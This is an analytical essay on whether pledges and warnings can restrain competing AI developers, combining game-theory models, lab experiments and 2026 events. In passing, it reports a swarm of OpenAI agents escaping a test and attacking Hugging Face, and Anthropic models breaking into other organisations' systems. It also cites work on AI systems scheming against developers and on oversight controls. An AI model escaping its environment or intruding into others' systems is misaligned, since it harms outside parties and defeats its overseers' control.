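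McDaniel tested talk before two different stag hunts. In the first, a player who knew the game was a stag hunt needed to be 67% sure the partner would cooperate before cooperating, and had a reason to mislead. In the second, the informed player needed to be only 40% sure and had no reason to mislead. Talk benefited the informed player only in the second game. Because the risk and the incentive to lie changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered, but it suggests that uncertainty about the game makes talk less robust than Charness's results imply.

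Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model directly. At the University of Birmingham, 160 participants each played once, choosing between an aggressive option and a peaceful one, both neutrally labelled. According to the instructions, each session of 20 people had two very tough players, eight fairly tough ones and ten normal ones. Participants knew their own type but not their partner's. Half the pairs could chat freely for three minutes before choosing.

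Khan used two sets of payoffs. In one, fear of the tough players should have spread until everyone was aggressive. In the other, normal players could reasonably hold back even if all the tough ones were aggressive. This is how many participants chose the aggressive option:

| | No talk | Three-minute chat |
|---|---|---|
| Fear should spread to everyone | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Normal players can hold back | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

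Talk almost eliminated aggression. But the predicted spread of fear hardly appeared, since the difference between 26 and 22 is not statistically significant. Khan suggests that participants didn't follow the long chain of reasoning about what others would think. They also had little reason to, because if every tough player was aggressive, a normal player in the top row gained only 0.16 points (about 8 pence) by being aggressive too.

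The experiment doesn't show that tough and normal players sent the messages the theory predicts. Participants wrote whatever they liked rather than choosing between "hawk" and "dove", and Khan doesn't report the messages by type. The theory's code would not have worked with these payoffs anyway, because under that code a fairly tough player would have averaged about 11.5 points by saying "dove" and then being aggressive, compared with about 10.8 by saying "hawk".

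Participants seem to have simply agreed to be peaceful and kept the agreement. Each cell of the table should have included four very tough players, who always earned more by being aggressive, yet only three participants in each chat cell were aggressive. At least one very tough player in each chat cell therefore gave up at least £1 by being peaceful. It is encouraging that some people did this after a three-minute chat, but it is not evidence that dominant racers can be persuaded when much more is at stake.

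Khan also tested whether an outsider can provoke conflict by recommending aggression, as in Baliga and Sjöström's later model. Aggression rose in some versions of the experiment, but the increase was never statistically significant.

### Do experiments on AI races include talk?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants played as rival companies. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned it more immediately. After each round from the fifth on, the race had a 20% chance of ending. The company in front then won 100 units, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

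Unsafe development risked a setback that could wipe out all the winner's earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. People were no safer at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be.

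The payoffs help explain why. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two companies that always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, and averages about 99 units. Its rival bears none of that risk. The experiment therefore lacks the shared catastrophe that makes an AI race a stag hunt, and its results are better evidence of the temptation to edge ahead than of restraint from fear of a common disaster.

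Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one of the main regressions, the odds were more than twice as high, but in the preplanned analysis the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. The most detailed regression supports that claim when both players had just chosen Safe, but in a simpler one, players who were ahead were if anything more likely to choose Unsafe.

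The participants could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk, but they couldn't send messages. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a rival's conduct, but not whether a promise would have changed what they did. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest studying commitment and coordinated slowdowns in later work.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later ran the same race with two to five language-model players. The players saw the state of the race and all previous choices, then chose without seeing each other's current decisions, again without talking. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond differently to their opponents, and some could state the rules but not keep track of the race. The models' behaviour is a poor guide to what companies would do.

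Experiments and simulations that do include talk don't test cheap talk before a one-time game. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *agi multi agent alignment simulation*, reports that AI players in a simulated race cooperated more when they communicated more. But these players always told the truth about their actions, so their messages were not cheap talk. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people chatted with an AI chatbot while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was high, and at first comparable to cooperation between humans. But because the same pair played repeatedly, a player who broke a promise could expect the other to respond in later rounds.

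The closest thing to an AI race with unverified reassurance is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as company executives and government leaders. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), its developers reported that firms tended to emphasise safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally". This is suggestive, but the game has no comparison group that plays without talking, and players may be acting out what they already believe about AI companies.

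### From students to companies and states

Talk may have more effect between real rivals than it does in the laboratory. Anonymous players who change partners can break a promise without later consequences, while the heads of AI companies know one another and will meet again. They can also talk for months, whereas Charness's senders could send only one sentence. Charness suspects that more personal contact makes people more reluctant to break an agreement, even one that nobody can enforce. The large effect of Khan's three-minute chat is consistent with this, though Khan didn't compare it with shorter or more formal messages.

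Other differences make talk less likely to help, and they seem more important. A student decides whether to keep a promise a minute after making it. An AI company may already have ordered its chips and promised investors a new model, which makes it more like Charness's senders who chose before they spoke. The students also had very little money at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of them broke their word for 30 pesetas a round, in a session where they earned about $10 on average. A company that won an AI race alone would gain far more.

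The number of players matters too. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in 1990 that, without communicating, small fixed groups could settle on the best outcome, while large groups failed because a single cautious member could spoil it. A slowdown among several companies in two or more countries has the same weakness if any one company can make restraint pointless for the rest.

A neutral proposal might help such a group. In another experiment that Crawford describes, players had to coordinate on one of several outcomes without talking. When the experimenter publicly suggested one that was efficient and fair, they coordinated on it 98% of the time, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When the suggestion favoured one player, they followed it only 16% of the time. Companies may therefore be more likely to follow a slowdown plan if it comes from someone other than the leading company and doesn't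 preserve that company's advantage.

Organisations also lack the personal honesty that helped in the laboratory. About a third of Charness's rabbit hunters admitted that they were hunting rabbits, although lying carried no penalty. The person who makes a company's pledge may mean it but be overruled by the board, or leave before it has to be kept. A government that makes a promise may likewise lose the next election. A rival then has to judge whether the people who will make the decision would want to keep someone else's promise.

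## How much can a rival learn from warnings that AI is dangerous?

No pledge can persuade a dominant racer, such as the developer with an L of 20 in the earlier example, to hold back. A warning about the technology might, because it can raise the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose the developer learns that the risk of catastrophe is twice what it thought, at 20% if one developer races and 24% if both do. Racing alone is now worth 4 to it on average instead of 7, while mutual restraint is still worth 6. It is no longer a dominant racer, and it will hold back if it is at least 53% confident that its rival will too.

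A company gains from its rival's caution whether or not the danger is real. AI labs have spent years warning that their technology could become extraordinarily dangerous, while the business of building it has grown enormously (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A rival therefore has to work out how much of a warning reflects the danger and how much reflects the lab's wish to slow its competitors.

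### Why a vague warning can be credible

One of the founding papers on cheap talk, *Strategic Information Transmission* by Crawford and Sobel (1982), deals with a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants to push the listener's decision in one direction. In an AI version of its standard example, the danger d is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the speaker knows d. The listener chooses a level of caution a, and would like it to equal the danger. The speaker would like it to be higher by b, the speaker's bias. Each loses the square of the distance from its ideal:

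listener's payoff = −(a − d)²

speaker's payoff = −(a − d − b)²

The listener does best by setting its caution to the average danger, given what it has heard.

Suppose b is 0.1 and the speaker reports an exact number. If the danger is 0.4, the speaker wants a caution of 0.5, so it reports 0.5. If the listener learns to subtract 0.1 from every report, the speaker reports 0.6 instead. Farrell and Rabin point out that this reasoning rules out only precise messages, not all informative ones. If the listener distinguishes just a few messages, the smallest available exaggeration may be bigger than the speaker wants.

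Suppose there are two messages, "the danger is low" and "the danger is high", and the speaker switches from one to the other at a cut x. A listener that hears "low" knows the danger is between 0 and x, so it sets its caution to x/2. If it hears "high", it sets its caution to (1 + x)/2. When the danger is exactly x, the speaker must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would move the cut. Its ideal, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two levels of caution:

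x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = ¼ + x/2

x = ½ − 2b

With a b of 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the listener's caution is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A speaker that sees a danger of 0.2 wants a caution of 0.3. It would like to exaggerate slightly, but "high" would overshoot its ideal by 0.35, while "low" undershoots it by only 0.15, so it truthfully says "low".

Three messages would not work at this level of bias. The speaker must be indifferent between the neighbouring messages at each cut, which makes each interval of danger longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 here. Three intervals would then add up to more than 1. In general, N messages can work only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)), a threshold that *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) takes from Crawford and Sobel. So b must be below 1/12 for three messages and below 1/4 for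 two. At a b of 0.25 the cut reaches zero, so the speaker would say "high" whatever the danger and the listener would learn nothing.

The next table gives the most informative equilibrium for several values of b. The last column is the percentage by which talk reduces the listener's average squared error.

| Bias b | Messages | Levels of caution the listener may choose | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
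| 0.02 | 5 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.50, 0.82 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.05, 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.50 | 0% |

Alarms are less informative than reassurances in this model. When b is 0.2, "high" raises the listener's caution only from 0.50 to 0.55, but "low" cuts it to 0.05. So rivals should take more notice when a company that usually wants them to be more careful announces that some risk has turned out to be small than when it raises another alarm. Something similar happens if the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is biased. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a version by Morgan and Stocken in which an unbiased speaker can reveal the exact danger only when the danger is low enough.

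Exaggeration doesn't increase the listener's caution on average, either. The listener allows for the bias, so average caution is 0.5 in every row of the table. Being vague also leaves the speaker worse off. When b is 0.1, the speaker's average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if the listener could rely on exact reports. A company with an incentive to exaggerate therefore has its own reason to want outsiders to check what it says.

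The limit of 0.25 applies to a single message that arrives reliably. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that if the two sides meet repeatedly, the listener can do better than ignoring the speaker, however large the bias is. Unreliable messages can help too. Blume and colleagues recount an example by Roger Myerson in which a speaker has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and sends it in only one of two situations. If no pigeon comes, the listener can't tell whether the speaker sent one, so it reacts less strongly to silence than it would if the pigeon were reliable. That can make honesty worthwhile for the speaker when a reliable message would have failed.

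### How biased is an AI company?

Whether a warning from an AI company can inform a rival depends largely on b, and nobody has measured it. But a small extension of the model shows what b depends on. Suppose the speaker loses s × (a − d)² when its rival's caution doesn't match the danger, and gains r × a from the rival's caution whatever the danger is. Its ideal is then a = d + r/(2s), so

b = r / (2s)

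Rivalry increases r and therefore the bias, b. Exposure to the same catastrophe increases s, because a company that might suffer from its rival's mistake wants the rival to judge the danger correctly. If r is 0.5 and s is 1, b is 0.25 and warnings are useless. If s doubles, b falls to 0.125, and warnings can tell the rival whether the danger is above or below 0.25.

Shared exposure doesn't entirely remove the bias. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each lab bears only part of the hazard that its own speed creates, so it chooses less caution than the others would like. Even a company with no interest in beating its rival would therefore want the rival to be somewhat more afraid than the facts justify. In the paper's illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through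 AI takeoff in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. If real labs also move this much faster than would suit them all, the bias b may be large.

A more basic problem with applying Crawford and Sobel's model to competitors is that it assumes the speaker loses something when the listener is too careful. An AI company might, if a false alarm made its rival ignore the next warning or turned regulators and investors against the whole industry. But if these losses are small, the company wants its rival to be as cautious as possible. It would then always choose the more alarming message, and the rival would learn nothing, just as it learns nothing from a pledge that every type of developer wants it to believe.

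In some games, such a speaker can be informative in equilibrium, but only because it is exactly indifferent between its messages. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) shows that some of these equilibria break down once the listener has even a tiny amount of private information. A rival that runs its own safety tests has much more private information than that.

The bias should also vary from one warning to another. If a company warns about a training method that it relies on as heavily as its rival does, a false alarm could slow both of them. If only the rival uses the method, the company loses nothing by exaggerating, so the rival has good reason to be suspicious.

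### Evidence that a company can hold back

Companies can offer evidence as well as opinion, because they test their models for dangerous capabilities. A former OpenAI researcher who led such work wrote in Lawfare that people had conceived of these tests as an "early warning system". The researcher thought Claude Opus 4 had triggered the warning in 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help ordinary people make biological weapons.

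*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (ICML 2026) examines two competing labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

One reason a warning can fail to make labs act is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, after the term for a system that responds late to a change in its conditions. The labs are afraid of losing their position in the race, so they set their threshold for acting too high for a warning to move them. Suppose both labs would benefit from doing the safety project together once the danger reached 0.4, but neither would risk going first until it reached 0.7. Both labs could then fully believe a warning that put the danger at 0.6 and still not act. As in the stag hunt, neither lab can learn from evidence about the danger whether the other will act.

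A lab may also disclose selectively to make a warning look more severe, which can undermine trust in the evidence that labs share. The effect can be large even if all the evidence is genuine. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a new training method is dangerous. A test sounds an alarm 80% of the time if the method is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe.

- If a company runs the test once and always publishes the result, an alarm raises the rival's estimate to 63%.
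- If it runs the test five times and publishes a single alarm whenever it gets at least one, an alarm raises the estimate only to 39%, because five tests of a safe method produce at least one alarm 67% of the time.
- If the rival knows that there were five tests and that the company publishes every alarm, a single alarm means that the other four results were clean. The estimate falls below 1%.

An honest company that ran the test only once suffers too if its rival can't tell how many results it has kept back.

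Economists have separate models for this situation, in which the speaker can withhold information but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls these models "verifiable disclosure." The rival can trust that a reported alarm really sounded, but it still doesn't know what the company left out. Outside evaluators can determine what is missing only if they see every test, including those the company would rather not publish.

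According to the early-warning paper, a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. In the example, a rival whose estimate had reached 39% and then ran the test itself would move to 72% after a second alarm and to 14% after a clean result. A company that expects such a check gains less by reporting selectively. The paper also assesses how well current early warning systems resist this kind of manipulation. It proposes a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI systems that scheme against their developers.

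### When a true warning speeds up the race

A rival may fully believe a warning and still respond by going faster. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure helped people fix the software, but it also let competitors know that Anthropic had a model that could find the flaws.

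In Ding's model, lab A may discover verifiable evidence of a danger and can either publish it or keep it secret. If A publishes, defenders take precautions such as patching software. A's rival, lab B, then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates. The warning proves the danger but doesn't directly reveal how advanced A's research is, though B can infer something about this because advanced labs find dangers more often.

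In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects turn up evidence of danger. Of these, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the others, so B initially thinks there is a 22% chance that A is advanced. Accelerating gives B a benefit of 10 if A is advanced and 0 otherwise, because B can still catch up with an advanced A and win part of the market. It also has a downside of 3 for B, which rises to 6 if the danger is real. Once a warning has confirmed the danger, B gains from accelerating only if it is more than 60% sure that A is advanced.

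Lab A gets a benefit R from publishing, and pays a cost that may be anything from 0 to 12 for work such as validating the evidence and removing sensitive details. If B accelerates, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't. Suppose R is 4:

1. If B never accelerated after a warning, advanced labs would publish as readily as others. B would be 70% sure that A was advanced, and would want to accelerate.
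2. If B always accelerated, advanced labs would publish only when the cost was below 1, and other labs when it was below 3. B would be only 44% sure that A was advanced, and would not want to accelerate.
3. In equilibrium, B accelerates after 61% of warnings. About 18% of advanced labs with evidence publish it, as do 28% of the others. B is then exactly 60% sure that A is advanced and is indifferent between its two choices.

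Ding proves that this is the only equilibrium in which labs issue warnings. If R is 1 or less, there is also a second equilibrium, in which every lab stays silent because it fears its rival's response.

A warning therefore raises B's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 20% to 100%, and of the probability that A is advanced from 22% to 60%. The first change makes accelerating less attractive and the second makes it more attractive, so a warning backfires when the second effect is larger. If a real danger reduced B's payoff from accelerating by at least 4, instead of 3, B would never accelerate after a warning.

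Ding notes that news of A's progress would discourage B rather than provoke it if A's lead were too large to overcome. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) similarly find that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. This complicates the early-warning paper's advice, because the rivals best able to check a warning are probably those with similar technology, and they are also the most likely to speed up when they hear it. In Gan's model, publishing capability findings slows the race if every lab does it at once, since no lab can then get ahead, but a single lab's warning doesn't have that effect.

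### Do these warnings make an accident more likely?

In the example, the defenders' precautions cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and B's acceleration adds 4. A warning therefore reduces risk on balance as long as B accelerates less than 75% of the time. How often B accelerates depends on R, the benefit A gets from publishing.

| A's benefit from publishing (R) | Chance that B accelerates after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
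|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 100% | +0.077 |

The changes are small because they are averages over all projects, and only a few per cent of projects lead to a warning.

In the first row, A's only reason to publish is to reduce the risk of an accident that would harm A. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce that risk in this case. Publishing costs A money and may shrink its lead, so A will publish only if it expects the precautions to outweigh the danger from B's acceleration. This holds even if B doesn't trust A's motives, but the accident has to threaten both labs. If a warning protected A's users while B's acceleration endangered other people, A might publish even though the total risk went up.

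The other rows add an outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. A moderate reward helps because it leads A to publish warnings it would otherwise withhold. When R is above 4.95, warnings make an accident more likely. An observer might not notice the problem, because from the first row to the third, every warning leaves B 60% confident that A is advanced. Labs publish more often, their warnings remain true, and B accelerates more often in response.

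Forcing labs to publish everything would solve the problem of selective disclosure, but B would then know that 70% of the labs with evidence were advanced, and would accelerate after every warning. Ding suggests also letting labs warn defenders confidentially. If R is 4 for a public warning and 3.75 for a confidential one, which reaches fewer defenders, about a third of the advanced labs that report do so confidentially. B then accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 percentage points.

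However, a confidential warning can't make a rival more careful, because the rival never hears it. Ding's model leaves out this benefit of public warnings, since B can only keep to its plan or go faster. If a warning could also persuade B to go slower than planned, as in the example with an L of 20, public warnings would look better than they do in the model. There is little evidence on whether warnings more often speed rivals up or slow them down. Ding accepts that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's April disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule, though OpenAI has reported starting work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

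### Agreeing on the evidence but not on what to do

A lab can prove that its model found a vulnerability or escaped from a test environment, but it can't prove in the same way that this doubles the chance of a catastrophe. The second claim is a judgement, and if the lab would benefit from a more frightened rival, it is still cheap talk with the same bias as before. Verification reduces what the lab can exaggerate, and how much is left depends on how closely the tests resemble the disaster people fear.

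Two labs that agree about the danger may still both speed up if each thinks it is the more careful one. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium".

If neither reasons this way, proof of danger can give each developer a reason to take the other's pledge seriously. Two developers with an L of 20 would both have broken a promise of restraint at the lower risk. Once both have seen proof that racing alone carries a 20% risk, each knows the other would rather keep the promise if it expected the same in return, although the promise still doesn't reveal what either plans to do.

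## Have AI companies' pledges told their rivals anything?

Rivals can learn about a company from how well it kept its earlier pledges. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. For example, they promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before release and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies later made the same commitments.

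In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights but keep the details secret for security, and a rival reading the same public material couldn't tell whether it did.

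All 16 companies made the commitments, so a rival couldn't tell from the signatures which company would score 83% and which far less. The scores are more informative, but mainly about how diligent and open a company is. None of the eight commitments required anyone to slow down, and a dominant racer with a good compliance department could have kept them all.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. They promised to publish policies for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Four more companies joined later. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies. Publication was the easiest part to check, and it distinguished between companies that had all signed the same pledge. The promise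 not to develop or deploy a model is much harder to check, since each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them. In a statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the companies' commitments but wrote that governments needed to enforce the transparency of the policies.

### Promises with an exit

Some of these policies allow a company to relax its safeguards if its rivals are careless. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

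Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first policy of this kind, and it originally included a promise to pause training if the company's safety measures fell behind its models. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to reach a dangerous level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued.

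A rival could fairly conclude that Anthropic keeps a promise only until doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage. But the rival can also learn what Anthropic is like from the retreat, in some ways more than from the original promise, because a company that only wanted to look cautious would have had good reason to keep the old wording. In the example with the catastrophe loss L, a developer holds back against a racing rival only if L is above 176. The 2023 policy suggested that Anthropic's L might be that high. The 2026 policy suggests that it isn't, or that Anthropic no longer thinks its own restraint would reduce the danger by much.

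These exit clauses resemble what a "fairly tough" developer admits in Baliga and Sjöström's model, that it would hold back if it were certain its rival would too. In that model, a dominant racer avoids this admission because it would make rivals less likely to hold back. A clause deep in a policy document probably doesn't affect rivals that way, and a dominant racer would like the freedom it provides. A rival can therefore infer that the company wouldn't hold back in every case, but not that it would hold back if others did.

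### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down deliberately.

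A player in a stag hunt can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. Many critics replied that the signatories could just stop, but that objection is fair only against someone who prefers restraint whatever others do. The AI Daily Brief had a better complaint, that people senior enough to propose a date or a first draft of criteria had proposed neither. The statement contained a warning and a request but no promise, so a rival had nothing to compare with the signatories' later conduct.

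The employees also signed as individuals, so their signatures didn't commit their employers to anything. A rival might still learn something about a company's staff, who could harm the company by leaving if it broke a pledge. But 1,100 signatures are hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the statement and declined to sign.

Amodei's essay of 12 September was more specific. Amodei proposed three steps:

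1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
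3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic's only unconditional promise was therefore to let people watch, and it had not promised to slow down by any particular amount.

Altman replied the same day. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he called the evaluators a great idea, said OpenAI would do the same and promised to share more soon. Musk endorsed the argument, saying "Dario is right", but promised nothing. Hassabis's remark in January about joining a universal pause was a conditional promise at most.

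On 29 September, six executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should have:

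- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, and it included no request to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly at the same event.

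Two more essays followed on 30 November, one of them by Amodei. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, impose speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace development generally. He also announced the delay to Anthropic's next model and a new rule that Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training it.

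Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay later that day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits to be revised over time, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Altman had also described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting all the leading developers to agree would be difficult. By early December, the developers had not agreed on a slowdown.

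The table sorts the main statements and acts of 2026 by kind.

| Date | Statement or act | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis would probably call for a pause if all competitors were certain to join | Conditional promise |
| June | Anthropic expects to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably do | Conditional promise |
| 28 July | Employees say that AI research may soon automate itself | Warning |
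| August | OpenAI slows development of its model Astra over cybersecurity concerns | Act, partly checkable |
| 12 September | Amodei says that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6–12 months | Warning |
| 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, will admit outside evaluators | Unconditional promise |
| 29 September | Six companies will adopt controls, audits and board oversight | Unconditional promise |
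| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR's evaluators have begun work | Checkable act |
| 30 November | Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible | Conditional promise |
| 30 November | Anthropic will observe a 14-day waiting period | Unconditional promise |
| November to January | Anthropic holds back the training of its next model | Checkable act |

The conditional promises differ in whether a rival can see that the condition has been met. Anthropic's June statement depended on other developers slowing down and on systems to verify the slowdown, and outsiders could observe both. Its promise to stop if it lost faith in safe AI depends on Anthropic's own beliefs. If the company keeps going, it can always say it is still optimistic, so a rival can never tell whether it has broken this promise.

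The accord's promise to stop models from hacking strangers is easy to believe, because a company has its own reasons to keep it, including avoiding lawsuits and embarrassment. Mascellino reports that Anthropic alone had disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems. Even a company determined to race would want controls that prevent this, so a rival can't use the promise to tell whether the company would hold back.

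### Would everyone have agreed anyway?

The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Perhaps they shared a fear and had been waiting for someone to speak first. They certainly had some of the same evidence. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Amodei urged every leading company to act as if its own agents had caused the incident, and noted that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

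But a company without any fear also had reasons to agree. An Anthropic employee had just publicly resigned, warning of possible doom, and *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a surge of public and congressional outrage that week. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken a few days later found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Deccan Chronicle reports that Altman justified the cost of focusing on safety by the need to maintain confidence in American AI companies, which any company that sells AI would want. Musk had a further reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

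Both explanations predict quick agreement, so a rival should look for evidence that fits one better than the other. The companies' actions before September are more useful because the essay didn't yet exist for them to copy. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on Astra, and Altman said in September that his company had been discussing pacing for weeks. The Astra decision suggests some willingness to accept a delay, but it came soon after the Hugging Face attack, when even a reckless company would have wanted to avoid a second one.

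When every company endorses a slowdown, the endorsements don't show rivals how the companies differ, so a statement that divided them would have been more informative. A few days before the employees published their statement in July, nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign. A rival could learn something about Anthropic from that, but still had to work out whether Anthropic was worried about misuse or wanted to protect sales of its own closed models.

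Public pressure to endorse a position makes endorsement less informative and silence more informative. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rival is 60% confident that a company is sincere, and thinks that 95% of sincere companies and 85% of insincere ones would have endorsed Amodei's essay under that much public pressure. An endorsement should raise the rival's confidence only to 63%, while silence should lower it to 33%.

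### What the evaluators could report

Anthropic took about five weeks to act on its promise of access. On 15 October, it announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR sent six people, and Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions.

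This is much better evidence than an endorsement. If the rival in the last example thinks that 60% of sincere companies would let evaluators in that quickly, but only 20% of insincere ones, its confidence that the company is sincere should rise from 63% to 83% when they arrive. If the company had let the date pass, that confidence should have dropped to 46%. These rates are guesses too, and the rate for insincere companies may be higher than 20%, because a company can let evaluators in and still race. The evaluators' arrival is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic is willing to be watched than that it is willing to slow down. Altman's promise on the same subject gives OpenAI's rivals the same kind of test.

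METR published its first findings on 5 November, estimating that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei had given the acceleration of AI research as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so an outside body had confirmed part of his warning. But METR had not confirmed that the acceleration was likely to end in disaster, the claim that would give a rival a selfish reason for caution.

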